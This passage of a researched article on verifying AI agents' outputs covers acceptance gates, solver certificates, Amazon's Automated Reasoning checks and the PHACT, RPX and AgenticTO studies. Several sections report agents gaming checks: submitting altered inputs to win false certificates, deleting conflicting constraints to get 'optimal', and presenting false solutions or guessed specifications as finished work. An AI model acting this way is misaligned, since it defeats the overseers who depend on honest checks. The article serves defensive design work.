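Six cases can miss many errors. For example, a draft with "500 or more" instead of "above 500" passes unless one case is a claim for exactly 500 francs. Cases at and just on either side of each threshold, plus one for each exception, are therefore more useful than typical ones. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends starting with scenarios generated from the rules, to check whether the rules are right, and then adding questions and answers in ordinary language, to check whether the model translates them correctly.

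Translating the formal rule back into prose gives another check. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried this with 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translated each rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and an SMT solver tested whether the two logical versions were equivalent. The two versions were equivalent for 45 to 67 percent of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law. Repairing the step that seemed to have failed raised this to 79 to 95 percent.

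Agreement between the two logical versions does not prove that the translation is faithful. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version produced from it will lack that condition too, and the second logical version will match the first. A misread rule can also run normally and produce the expected result. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* that 260 of 950 machine-written encodings gave the right solver verdict without being equivalent to the reference version.

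Automatic comparison is more useful for deciding what people should read. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this on rules about who may see or change which data. One model, combined with some fixed checks, flagged 73 of 714 sentences for review, and these contained 24 of the 31 real errors. A reviewer could find about three quarters of the errors by reading a tenth of the sentences. A second model caught 26 errors, and the two models together missed only 4.

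The last step is adoption. In Handschuh and colleagues' design, a draft that passes every test is only "adoptable", and a person then adopts, edits or refuses it. That person needs the authority to decide whether the firm wants to be bound by the rule, because the tests show only that it gives the expected answers on the chosen cases. The record should include the person's name, the version and the date, so that others know whom to ask when the rule produces a strange result.

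### Hard rules and preferences

A hard rule excludes every plan that breaks it, whereas a preference only lowers the score of a plan that falls short of it. The solver weighs that shortfall against the rest of the objective.

Suppose the workshop's owner would merely like a third of the pieces to be tables. That is the same as wanting at most two chairs per table, so let *s* be the number of chairs beyond that limit and *p* the penalty for each one. The hard rule gives way to two constraints and a new objective:

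s ≥ c − 2t and s ≥ 0; maximize 45c + 80t − ps

With 100 chairs and 40 tables, s is 20. If p is 30, this plan scores 7,700 − 600 = 7,100. That beats the 6,800 for 80 chairs and 40 tables, so the solver chooses it despite the preference. If p is 60, the plan scores only 6,500, and the solver returns to 80 chairs. The choice changes at p = 45, which is the profit on one chair.

The penalty is therefore a business decision about how much profit the firm would give up to keep the mix of products. A legal limit should normally be a hard constraint, because a profitable enough plan can outweigh any fixed penalty.

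### When rules conflict

Suppose the workshop signs a contract for at least 45 tables and keeps all its other constraints, including the hard rule on tables. The solver returns "infeasible", which doesn't show which of the five constraints conflict. Many solvers can also find a minimal conflicting set, a group of constraints that cannot all hold together but can if any one is dropped.

One method is to remove the constraints in turn and solve again each time. Without the limit on machine hours, the workshop's problem is still infeasible, so the method discards that limit. It discards the limit on chairs and the rule on tables for the same reason. Without the sales limit on tables, a plan exists, so the method puts that limit back. It also has to keep the contract. The conflict comes down to two lines:

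t ≥ 45 and t ≤ 40

The solver has no basis for choosing between them, because reducing the contract by 5 tables and raising the sales limit by 5 are changes of the same size, and the specification doesn't include the cost of either. The owner may know that 40 was a forecast made before the new customer appeared. In that case the limit should be raised to 45, and at normal prices the best plan is 87 chairs and 45 tables, for a profit of 7,515. But if 40 is the most the workshop can deliver, the workshop has to renegotiate the contract.

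An agent with permission to edit the specification could end the conflict by deleting either line, and the solver would then return "optimal". Handschuh and colleagues want a person to resolve such conflicts, with no built-in order of priority that settles them silently. A firm can decide in advance that, say, legal limits override contracts, but a person should make and record that decision too.

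Resolving one conflict may reveal another. The contract for 90 chairs mentioned earlier conflicted with the sales limit on tables. Raising that limit would not be enough, because 90 chairs and the 45 tables they require take 405 machine hours, and the workshop has 400.

Real policies contain such clashes too. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues used Amazon's service to translate Ryanair's refund policy into logic. The policy rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later grants them in special circumstances, such as denied boarding. The automatic translation missed that the second rule was an exception to the first and made both unconditional. When the researchers tested the case of a passenger denied boarding, the service returned "impossible" and listed the two rules. The document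 made clear how to fix this clash, but only the airline could settle the meaning of some other passages, such as whether passengers delayed by five hours can get a refund if they travelled anyway.

### Rules in an engine or rules in the prompt?

Translating rules into constraints would be unnecessary if a model could read the policy and apply it. In October 2026, Handschuh and colleagues at the University of St. Gallen compared the hybrid design described earlier, in which a rule engine directs the conversation, with a model that received the rules in its prompt and ran the whole conversation. The main test used invented intake protocols, which are questionnaires that decide where to send a case, with 4 to 96 questions each.

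| Test | Hybrid correct | Model alone correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intake, up to 48 questions | 60 of 60 at each length | 58 or more of 60 |
| Intake, 64 questions | all | 39 of 60 |
| Intake, 96 questions | all | 31 of 60 |
| Telephone triage, first version | 243 of 280 | 274 of 280 |
| Telephone triage, corrected version | 278 of 280 | 274 of 280 |
| Extracting data with a small open model | 45% | 60% |

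The hybrid decided all 770 intake runs correctly across all lengths. The model alone made 50 errors at the two longest lengths, 64 and 96 questions, and Handschuh and colleagues classed 45 of them as unsafe. The 95% intervals for its success rate are 52 to 76 percent at 64 questions and 39 to 64 percent at 96. These intervals overlap, so the further drop from 64 to 96 questions could be due to chance, but the gap between the model alone and the hybrid is far too large for that.

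The hybrid also worked with weaker models. The same model with its reasoning mode off decided 10 of 30 conversations correctly on its own and all 30 in the hybrid. Of six models small enough to run on local hardware, none met the researchers' standard alone, including the largest, which had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In the hybrid, one with 9 billion was sufficient for single decisions. This matters to a firm that cannot send its data to an outside provider.

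In several other tests, the model alone did as well as the hybrid or better. With up to 48 questions, its accuracy was not measurably lower. It reviewed a set of five tidy documents correctly in all 12 runs, at 0.28 cents instead of the hybrid's 0.72 and in a third of the time. In long conversations, the two cost about the same because providers charge less for text that a model has already processed.

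In telephone triage, which sorts callers by urgency, the hybrid matched the model working alone only after the correction to its judging step described earlier. The recorded verdicts had shown that all the hybrid's errors came from that step. In the extraction test, the hybrid accepted a value only if it came with an exact quotation from the document. The small model often failed to copy the text exactly, so the rule rejected correct values.

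Handschuh and colleagues fixed their designs and criteria before running the tests, but most of the data were synthetic and most of the measurements used a single family of models. They also built the rule engine themselves. The break-even point near 64 questions therefore applies to their protocols and their model, and a stronger model could well change it.

Exact rules can greatly improve one step of a process without changing many final decisions. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested MedDEx, a medical system that combines a model with rules to plan treatment from clinical guidelines. Removing the program that calculates a tumour's stage lowered staging accuracy by 18.8 percentage points, but agreement with the reference treatment at the end of the process fell by only 1.3 points.

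### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Since August 2025, Amazon has offered a service that turns policies into logic. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document of up to 50,000 characters, and language models extract variables and rules from it. The service produces a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from. The customer reviews the rules, tests them and saves a version that can't be edited, which can then be used to check a chatbot's answers.

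Each check has two steps, as AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes. Several language models independently translate the question and answer into logic, and the service measures how far their translations agree. An SMT solver then compares the translation with the rules. The main results are:

- "Valid": the rules prove the answer.
- "Invalid": the rules contradict the answer.
- "Satisfiable": the answer could be true or false, depending on facts that nobody has stated.
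- "Impossible": the facts contradict the rules or each other, or the rules themselves conflict.
- "Translation ambiguous": the models disagree about what the text means.

An and colleagues illustrate "satisfiable" with a park that charges $50 for admission, less in the low season, and gives seniors a discount. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot says no. This is correct only if the senior doesn't use credits, which the park sells at 60 cents per dollar of admission. The ordinary senior price is $35.75 with tax, but using $15 of credit lowers the total to $35.34, even though it reduces the discount. The service returned one scenario with credits and one without. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judging without a solver, both accepted the chatbot's answer.

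AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" in detecting correct responses. But in Amazon's research paper, An and colleagues ran 1,689 checks with rules that no person had reviewed, and the service approved only 169 of 1,131 correct answers (14.9 percent). It also approved 10 of the 558 answers that it should not have approved.

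An and colleagues' headline figure of 99.4 percent "soundness" is the share of all checks that did not end in a wrongful approval. A service that never approved anything would score 100 percent, and they acknowledge that abstaining raises the score. Of the 179 answers the service approved, 5.6 percent were wrong.

After human reviewers spent several hours working on the Ryanair rules, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers instead of 11, and wrongful approvals fell from two to none. There were only 62 test cases, and the reviewers had used some of them while revising the rules.

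Amazon ran these tests itself on an adapted data set that it has not released, so outsiders cannot repeat them exactly. The researchers made many of the wrong answers by mechanically altering correct ones, and An and colleagues note that a chatbot's real mistakes may look different.

According to the documentation, a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. In AWS's example, if no variable records whether a doctor's note is genuine, the service might approve the statement that a student can hand in homework late because of a fake note. The service supports only US English. It returns findings without blocking anything, so the customer's own software has to decide whether to release an answer.

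### Rules that resist encoding

Some rules have no testable condition. *interwhen* gives the examples "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction". Words such as "reasonable" and "material" are also hard to test because they leave the decision to whoever applies the rule. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which converts policy documents into rules, found that ambiguous or context-dependent wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules. It also warns that a compact rule language may not be able to express conditions about time or probability.

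Having language models draft the same rule many times can reveal vague wording. *Automatic Generation of Executable BPMN Models from Medical Guidelines* (2026) used three language models to turn the kidney-disease policies of three Japanese municipalities into executable processes, with 100 drafts per policy from each model. The drafts' agreement about individual patients was at least 0.918 for the clearest policy and at most 0.077 for the vaguest, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Wide disagreement is a good reason to ask the policy's owner what it means, but close agreement does not prove that the drafts are correct, since they may all share the same misreading.

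A firm can replace a vague word with a number, for example by treating any change below 2 percent of a portfolio as immaterial. Everyone then gets the same answer, but a 1.9 percent change that an experienced manager would have questioned will count as immaterial.

A model can also apply the vague rule and a person can review the result. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) tested a model on 36 policy rules and 11 loan applications. The model correctly marked 11 of 13 known policy exceptions and found others that the bank's staff had not marked, such as missing collateral. It also flagged some rules wrongly, but nobody counted how often because classifying all 396 results would have taken too much expert time. A model's judgement may help a reviewer, but a gate that relies on it is checking a value supplied by a model.

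A firm can often encode the clear cases and leave only the unclear ones to judgement. For "reasonable hotel costs", it might approve anything up to 200 francs a night, refuse anything above 400, and send the rest to a manager. The manager's decisions can later serve as test cases if the firm narrows the range left to judgement.

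## When can an acceptance gate be trusted?

A gate can hold a correctly written rule and still pass a bad plan, for instance because the agent gave it different numbers from those in the request. Five conditions guard against such errors:

| Condition | What could happen in the workshop without it |
|---|---|
| The request fixes the inputs, and the model cannot change them | The owner asks about 100 chairs, the agent submits 80, and the gate passes the plan |
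| The gate computes every quantity that it tests | The agent reports 395 machine hours for a plan that takes 405 |
| The gate works independently of the program that produced the result | A bug in the solver distorts both the plan and its check |
| The gate can return "unknown" | A server failure counts as a rejection or, worse, as a pass |
| The log holds everything needed to repeat the check | Nobody can find out later which sales limit the gate used |

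The best evidence on the first two conditions comes from Vyas and Stoev's test of the PHACT (Physics-Anchored Certification) system on the fifty design goals mentioned earlier.

### PHACT's results in five fields

PHACT, published in June 2026, covers drone rotors, DNA strands, pairs of orbiting stars or black holes, electrical filters and drug particles. For each field, Vyas and Stoev wrote ten feasible goals and five that no design can meet (50 and 25 in total). Their main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

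The model proposes a complete design and submits it to a program that contains the field's published equations. For a filter made of a resistor R and a capacitor C, the program computes the cutoff frequency, 1/(2πRC), and compares it with the goal. It either certifies the design or returns the violated condition, the required value and the value the design produced, so the model can revise it. Successful runs typically needed one or two calls to the program.

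The number of feasible goals that ended with a valid design rose from 26 to 44 out of 50. None of the remaining six was a false acceptance. Two runs timed out, three stopped without a verdict, and in one the model wrongly declared the goal impossible.

For the impossible goals, the model working alone produced seven designs that the physics program accepted when Vyas and Stoev checked them afterwards. Five were in astrophysics. Telling the model that it could answer "impossible" reduced the number of accepted designs to two, but the model then also refused four feasible goals.

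### How a correct calculation certified the wrong system

A design can pass a check for an impossible goal if it answers a different goal. The astrophysics tasks show how. They concern the chirp mass, a quantity that determines how the gravitational waves from two orbiting objects change as the objects spiral together:

M = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

One goal is to verify that the chirp mass is 50 solar masses when the two masses are fixed at 36 and 29 solar masses. The correct value is 28.1, so the system should refuse.

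In a simple version of the gate, the model calls a tool with two masses and a claimed chirp mass, and the tool checks whether they agree. But the model can submit masses other than the ones it was asked about. To support a claimed chirp mass of 50 solar masses, for example, it can submit two objects of 57.4 solar masses each. The tool's calculation is correct, but the system issues a certificate for the wrong pair of objects. Vyas and Stoev ran three goals of this kind five times each, and the simple gate issued a false certificate in 10 of the 15 trials.

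The condition that the masses were fixed appeared only in the prompt, so the tool could not enforce it. PHACT solves this by sending the fixed values directly to the checker as read-only inputs. The model can set only the variables the request leaves open, and the checker itself computes the value under test. In the chirp-mass example, the request leaves nothing open, so the checker computes 28.1 and refuses.

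With the inputs bound in this way, the gate issued no false certificates in 80 adversarial trials. Fifty trials covered all 25 impossible goals with two models, Gemini and Llama 3.3 70B. The other 30 used the astrophysics goals, half with more randomness in the model's output and half with an old software bug restored. In the matching astrophysics trials, the simple gate issued false certificates in 6 of 15 and 3 of 15. Across all five fields, it did so for only 2 of 25 goals with Gemini and 1 of 25 with Llama, so the weakness mainly affects requests to verify something about a fixed system.

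Businesses make many requests of that kind, such as checking whether a particular order is within budget or a roster meets the staffing rules. A tool that takes the order's value from the agent has the same weakness as the simple chirp-mass gate. The tool should instead take the order number from the request and look up the value itself.

### What holds by construction and what the trials show

A model that cannot change the fixed inputs or write the result cannot forge a certificate by altering them. This guarantee follows from the design of the interface and holds for any model, provided the software enforces the restriction. The trials tested that enforcement, but they could not have established the guarantee by themselves. Even if the 80 trials were a random sample, the 95% interval for the rate of false certificates would extend to about 4.5%.

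The figure of 10 in 15 also proves that the weakness exists, but it is a poor estimate of how often the weakness would matter elsewhere. Vyas and Stoev used the setting with the least randomness and found that repeated runs at that setting made identical tool calls. Five repeats of a goal may therefore add little information, and the result may amount to two goals out of three.

Someone must also set the gate's inputs to the right values. Vyas and Stoev knew which quantities their own goals fixed, but a firm might have a language model extract them from an email. If the model misreads a number, the error becomes a read-only input and the gate enforces it. The firm can avoid this by taking the values from its order system or asking the customer to confirm them.

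Both researchers work for Heysuvi Labs, which paid for the study and offers a product based on PHACT. They have published their code and recorded outputs, so outsiders can recheck the certificates. A newer model than Gemini 2.5 Flash might well produce more than 26 valid designs without help, which would leave less for the loop to improve. Llama matched Gemini's 26 designs when working alone but gained less from PHACT, reaching only 33, mostly because it often wrote the corrected value in its text without submitting it to the checker. For two of the fields, a short conventional solver worked without a language model.

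### Checking without trusting the solver

Simple arithmetic can check a plan's numbers without the solver. But "infeasible" and "optimal" are claims about every possible plan, so inspecting one plan cannot confirm either status.

Solvers sometimes get these claims wrong. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found errors in five solvers. One of them, the logic solver clasp, reported "unsatisfiable" for a problem with two solutions. The same bug could make it report a suboptimal solution as optimal. The bug affected only an unusual form of input, and clasp's maintainers fixed it within days, but a user who encountered it would have had no warning.

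The usual remedy is for the solver to write out a proof, which a smaller program checks step by step. Philipp also found errors in three such checkers, one of which accepted a final step with no justification. His own system uses two separately written checkers for most kinds of proof. AI agents wrote all the code, as well as mathematical proofs that the checkers are sound. Other software checked those proofs.

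A valid proof can also be about the wrong problem. Sundance, another solver that Philipp tested, ignored commands to withdraw earlier statements. It proved that all the statements together were contradictory, even though the user had withdrawn the one that caused the contradiction. As with the chirp mass, the checker has to take the problem from the original source.

Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RPX*, apply this principle to agents that rewrite optimization problems to make them easier to solve. In the workshop, for example, an agent could delete the limits on machine hours and chairs. The table rule already requires c ≤ 2t, and at most 40 tables can be sold, so:

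2c + 5t ≤ 4t + 5t = 9t ≤ 360, which is below 400

c ≤ 2t ≤ 80, which is below 100

The deletion is therefore safe, but it would be wrong in a month with only 350 machine hours, because the short version would still allow 80 chairs and 40 tables, which take 360 hours.

RPX accepts a rewritten problem only with a certificate that every feasible plan for the original can be converted into a feasible plan for the new version that scores at least as well, and that the same holds in reverse. Neither problem can then have a better best score than the other, so their best scores are equal. The two problems need not allow exactly the same plans, so the agent can remove wasteful ones.

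RPX reads both problems and generates the full list of checks from them, so an agent cannot leave out a constraint. It also calculates with exact fractions, which avoids the rounding tolerances of ordinary solvers. Bai and colleagues tested RPX on agents' rewrites of 240 standard problems. It accepted all 240 certificates, with a median checking time of 0.312 seconds and a maximum of 57.8 seconds. It rejected all 12,544 certificates they had deliberately made invalid and all 240 they had paired with the wrong problems.

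These figures don't measure how often an agent could produce a valid certificate unaided, because Bai and colleagues prepared the certificates after choosing the rewrites. They have tested the checker, which has about 3,900 lines of code, but have not formally proved it correct.

A second checker written from scratch catches many coding errors, but both programs may follow the same mistaken instructions. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own checker, which shares no code with the program it checks but relies on the same written specification. If a handbook overstates the workshop's capacity as 450 machine hours, two programmers who work from it will both write a gate that allows too many hours.

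### Refusals, unknowns and failed calls

A result that does not pass may be wrong, unproved or unchecked, and each case calls for a different response. RPX returns "accepted", "invalid" or "resource limit". "Invalid" means the certificate failed, which can happen even if the rewritten problem is correct. "Resource limit" means the check ran out of time or memory, so a longer run might produce an answer.

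PHACT returns "impossible" when several distinct designs have failed for the same physical reason. As with LLM-Modulo, repeated failure does not prove that no solution exists. "No design found" would be more accurate unless the equations themselves rule out every design.

Technical failures need a category separate from passes and refusals. Handschuh and colleagues distinguish a failed call, a reply in the wrong format, an unclear judgement and a question that the rules leave open. Suppose a purchasing gate queries a database for the remaining budget and gets no response. If the gate treats this as a refusal, the agent may cut an order that was within budget, and if it treats it as a pass, the firm may overspend. The gate should hold the order and retry the query, without having the model revise the order.

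### What to tell the model after a rejection

After a genuine refusal, the system can return the reason to the model and let it try again. Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, keeps the process at the same step, gives the model the rejected output and the complaint, and permanently records every version. If the retries run out, the run ends as a failure and the system does not release the last attempt. Limiting retries controls costs and also matters for safety, because each attempt is another chance for an imperfect gate to accept a bad result. Handschuh and colleagues also stop when the same error message occurs twice in a row.

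The content of feedback can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) compared four levels of feedback for a model answering questions about what a machine must do. Final accuracy was 55.4 percent without feedback and 58.5 percent when the model learned only that its answer had been rejected. It rose to 80.0 percent when the model learned which requirement it had violated, and to 98.5 percent when it also received a counterexample, a specific situation in which its answer would break the requirement.

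In some tasks the gate can also list valid alternatives. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two small models plan moves in 50 text-based games, with at most four calls per game. With the original error message, the models won 14 and 8 games. When the message also gave the position of the error and the rejected command, they won 18 and 9. When it listed up to 12 valid commands as well, they won 36 and 29. Ordinary sentences worked about as well as a structured format. In a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight with the original message produced no further wins.

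Poor feedback can even lead a model to remove a genuine constraint. In *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026), a weaker model wrote specifications for 14 infeasible problems. When told only that the solver had found no solution, it presented false solutions to 11. When the message listed a minimal set of conflicting constraints and noted that the problem might be infeasible, the number fell to 1. A stronger model gave no false solutions with either message.

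Detailed feedback helps less when the repair is obvious. In PHACT's filter task, the model could calculate the right resistor value directly, and every kind of feedback led to a valid design in 1.5 attempts or fewer on average. In a DNA task with two linked constraints, feedback that named the input to change and described its effect on the result reduced the average from 2.50 attempts to 1.70.

Most of these comparisons are between one message and another, and leave open whether repair beats starting again. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested that question with mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Each model had four attempts per problem:

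| What the model saw | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 problems | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof and the error message | 40 | 12 |

No kind of feedback in the study was clearly better than a fresh start. The models often copied the failed proof, DeepSeek-Prover in 61 percent of its attempts and Qwen in 17 percent. The error message offset most of the damage for Qwen but not for DeepSeek-Prover.

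Proofs differ from business plans, and a Lean error message rarely lists valid next steps. Still, anyone building a repair loop should compare it with the same number of fresh attempts. The comparison is easy to run and may show that the model does better without seeing its rejected answer.

### What replaying a log proves

To repeat a gate's decision, a reviewer needs the request, the bound inputs, the submitted result, any data the gate looked up, and the exact versions of the rules and the checking program. The reviewer doesn't need the language model, because the log already contains its output.

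He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, tested whether the order of evidence affects a gate's decision. Their agent collects evidence about software, such as whether a proposed change will pass its tests. They shuffled the evidence from recorded runs into 25 different orders and reran the gate on each, and the decision never changed. An auditor could therefore confirm that the recorded evidence justified the recorded decision.

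A fresh run could still end differently, because the model might submit different evidence. The order of submission also matters during a run, because the gate can reject an item that contradicts better evidence it already has. Replay starts after these choices, so it does not test them.

Setting the model's randomness to zero does not solve the problem either. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of operations and on how many requests the provider processes together. The provider may also update the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, therefore treats running the same prompt a month later as a new experiment. A model on the firm's own computer can repeat a run exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

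An agent can reach the same decision in every run but take different actions. In a case from *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), an agent quarantined a trade record with a negative price in all three runs but used its tool for alerting a person in only one. A log of the final decisions would show perfect agreement, so if company policy requires the alert, the gate has to check for it separately.

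### Failures that nobody foresaw

A gate may catch only the failures its designers had in mind. In a small example from Ray and Goyal, a gate ran one test on each program across 15 programming tasks. One model's first answers all passed, but one of them failed the full set of tests, which the gate did not have. Better feedback could not have helped, because the gate had detected no failure.

Testing the gate itself has a similar limit. Philipp planted known types of defects in his system to see whether its safeguards would stop them, and he notes that this method cannot find attacks nobody has thought of.

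The objection is partly right, because a gate can't check a requirement that nobody has written down. But the people who write a gate need to foresee only the requirements, which is easier than foreseeing every mistake. The workshop's gate recomputes the machine hours whether the agent forgot the limit, misread it or made an arithmetic error. RPX likewise needs no list of the ways an agent might damage an optimization problem.

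A certificate can make that gap easier to see by stating its scope. Philipp's system attaches a list of every unverified assumption behind its result. The workshop's certificate could state that the gate checked machine hours, sales limits and the share of tables, but not timber stocks or delivery dates. The owner would then know what to check before approving the plan.

The gate's scope can also grow. If the workshop runs out of timber halfway through a plan, it can add a timber constraint and run the new gate on old plans from the log to see which others would have failed. The agent whose work the gate checks should not be able to edit these constraints. Philipp has each specification reviewed and then locked, although he points out that the locked specification may still be wrong.

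Adding rules after a failure works well when the failure does little harm, such as a delayed batch of tables. It is a poor way to discover the requirements for a bridge or a drug, where the people writing the rules need to find the missing conditions before anyone uses the result.

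## Can a design pass every check and still be the wrong design?

Suppose the workshop's owner asks for at least a third of the pieces to be tables, but the agent writes t ≤ (c + t)/3 instead of t ≥ (c + t)/3, which allows at most a third. The solver returns 100 chairs and 40 tables, with a profit of 7,700 and the status "optimal". The status is correct for the specification the agent wrote, but the plan breaks the owner's rule.

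A gate that stores the owner's rule separately would reject this plan, as it did when the agent left the rule out. But the plan passes if the gate takes its rules from the agent's specification. The plan's certificate compares 120 (three times the number of tables) with 140 pieces, the same two figures that earlier led to a rejection. Read-only inputs like PHACT's would not help, because every number in the specification is right. The owner also has little reason to suspect an error, because 7,700 looks better than the correct 6,800.

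Misreadings are hard to spot partly because the rest of the specification is often sound. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 faulty specifications from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. On average, about a third of the variables, constraints and objectives in each specification were wrong, though this figure is rough because another language model did the grading.

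### Fifty briefs for structural parts

In November 2026, Yang and Wang reported an unusually detailed test of this problem using AgenticTO, the system that decides where to put material inside a mechanical part. The test used 50 written briefs. Forty included everything the agent needed. Seven left out a fact that changes the design. For example, one described a sensor arm that "attaches to the robot frame" without specifying where it attaches or which way is down. The other three were impossible, including one for an arm that turns freely on a hinge pin with nothing else to hold it up.

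Before solving starts, 13 rules test the specification. For example, the supports must stop the part from moving or turning, and no load may lie entirely inside a region that must stay empty. After solving, the certificate confirms that the design has stopped changing appreciably, that the forces balance within a small tolerance, that the part has the permitted amount of material, and that the reserved solid and empty regions are intact. It also records whether the graphics card ran out of memory.

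Neither set of checks compares the specification with the brief. To measure that, Yang and Wang prepared a reference specification for each brief and a program to compare it with the agent's version. An outcome counted as right if the two matched or if the agent refused an impossible brief. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol:

| What the agent could do | Right outcomes, of 50 | Wrong specifications delivered as finished | Questions asked |
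|---|---|---|---|
| Write the specification from the brief | 37 | 1 | none |
| The same, with error messages about the format | 42 | 4 | none |
| Use geometry tools, but not ask questions | 44 | 6 | none |
| Use geometry tools and ask questions | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Use geometry tools and ask only about values it had labelled as assumed | 47 | 3 | 6 |

A conventional parser without a language model got 9 right.

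### More right specifications, and more wrong ones

When the agent had only the brief, it failed 13 times. Twelve of these failures were obvious because it produced no valid specification. The geometry tools let it place supports and loads, draw the result and test it against the rules. Adding these tools fixed eight of the failures and caused one new one.

However, Yang and Wang had told the agent to choose a reasonable value wherever the brief didn't give one. It now delivered six wrong specifications as finished work, and all six passed every rule. In five, it had guessed a missing fact. In the sixth, it had added solid mounting bosses to a television bracket, although the brief was complete and didn't include any.

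The consequences varied. A gearbox bracket had almost nothing to carry its intended load. Another part was 2.6 times as flexible as the intended design. Three others used 3 to 10 percent more material than intended and were slightly stiffer, which an engineer could mistake for an improvement. In the last case, the agent guessed the size of the load, but this hardly affected the shape.

The agent listed its guesses in its closing message in all six cases. But it also mentioned assumptions in its messages for the 41 correct specifications, so a reader could not have used these mentions to pick out the wrong specifications.

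Yang and Wang caution against crediting the geometry tools with the whole improvement. Format error messages alone brought the total to 42, so most of the gain may have come from repairing malformed specifications.

### What the rules caught

Yang and Wang also planted faults, one at a time, in the 47 reference specifications that passed every rule. The first four kinds of fault in the table correspond to particular rules, and the last five change what the engineer asked for.

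| Planted fault | Specifications tested | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| All forces set to zero | 47 | 47 |
| Supports that hold the part in only one direction | 47 | 47 |
| Load inside a region that must stay empty | 8 | 8 |
| Load on a fully fixed support | 46 | 43 |
| Forces pointing the opposite way | 47 | 0 |
| Forces 1,000 times too large | 47 | 0 |
| Wrong amount of material | 47 | 0 |
| Solid block that nobody requested | 47 | 6 |
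| Support on the opposite face | 38 | 15 |

The rules caught 145 of the 148 faults of the kinds they check for (98 percent) and 21 of the 226 that changed the intent (9 percent). They caught those 21 only because the change happened to break another rule, for instance when the solid block overlapped an empty region. A bracket with its load reversed is still a valid structural problem, just as "at most a third" is a valid business rule. The percentages depend on which faults Yang and Wang chose to plant, so they don't estimate how often an agent's own mistakes would go undetected.

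The rules are still useful because they stop some errors that the certificate misses. In one impossible brief, for a valve bracket, the load acts inside a region that must stay empty. With the rules switched off, the solver finished normally and the design passed every numerical check, although it was about 380 million times as flexible as one with the load moved onto solid material. The simulation gives empty space a tiny stiffness to keep the equations solvable, so the solver could compute an accurate solution even though a load on empty space is physically meaningless.

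### Asking the user

The agent corrected all six wrong specifications when it was allowed to ask the user questions. Each question offers two to four concrete readings of the brief. In the experiment, a script with access to the reference specification played the user. It chose the matching reading or, if none matched, supplied the missing facts. A real engineer may not know the answer or may choose the wrong option, so Yang and Wang treat the resulting 50 out of 50 as an upper bound.

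The agent asked 14 questions about the seven incomplete briefs and 45 questions about 26 of the complete ones. Yang and Wang did not check how many of those 45 the brief already answered. Only one of the six corrections involved a complete brief, so most of the 45 questions probably did not help. An engineer who has to keep confirming what the brief says may also start approving answers without reading them.

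To reduce the burden, the agent can label each value as stated, derived or assumed, and be allowed to ask only about the assumed ones. This cut the number of questions to six, with none about complete briefs, but three outcomes became wrong. In all three, the agent had labelled the faulty item as assumed but didn't ask about it. A system could refuse to release a design until the user has settled every assumption that affects it, though Yang and Wang have not tested this. It could still require many questions. In a run where the agent labelled values but couldn't ask, the labels flagged all eight wrong specifications but also 25 of the 39 right ones, even without counting labels on the material's properties.

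Claude Opus 5.5, the second model in the study, asked far fewer questions. With the same tools and permission to ask, it asked seven questions, got 46 briefs right and delivered four wrong specifications, compared with 42 right and eight wrong from the brief alone. Two of the four errors were guesses about a missing load, which a question could have settled. In the other two, the agent used kilonewtons for the forces but left the material's stiffness in megapascals, which made the material 1,000 times too stiff. Yang and Wang afterwards tried a simple test for implausible stiffness, which flagged both of these errors and none of the right specifications. Having a model compare pictures of the setup with the brief corrected one of the guesses.

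The gap between 50 and 46 is small enough to be due to chance. The models differ much more in how often they ask questions, so giving an agent a way to ask doesn't ensure that it will.

### The authors' own judgement

The results depend on which readings the authors counted as correct. They drafted the reference specifications with help from Claude Opus 5.5, which they later tested. Wang then reviewed 41 disputed outputs and accepted 19 as reasonable alternative readings. Yang judged the same 41 without knowing which model or setup had produced them, and agreed with Wang on 33.

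Before this review, the geometry tools had raised right outcomes from 37 to 42 and wrong deliveries from 1 to 8. After it, the increases were from 37 to 44 and from 1 to 6. If the tools made no difference, a change in right outcomes at least as large as the one before the review, in either direction, would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time. For the change after the review, the figure was 3.9 percent, and reversing a single verdict could push it above the customary limit of 5 percent. The score of 50 with questions was the same under both authors' verdicts.

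The increase in wrong deliveries is better supported. It was larger before the review than after it, and it appeared again in a second run of all 50 briefs. In that run, there were 3 wrong deliveries from the brief alone and 8 with the tools. Independent engineers have not yet judged the briefs, and Yang and Wang list that among the next steps.

### A matching specification, solved on another grid

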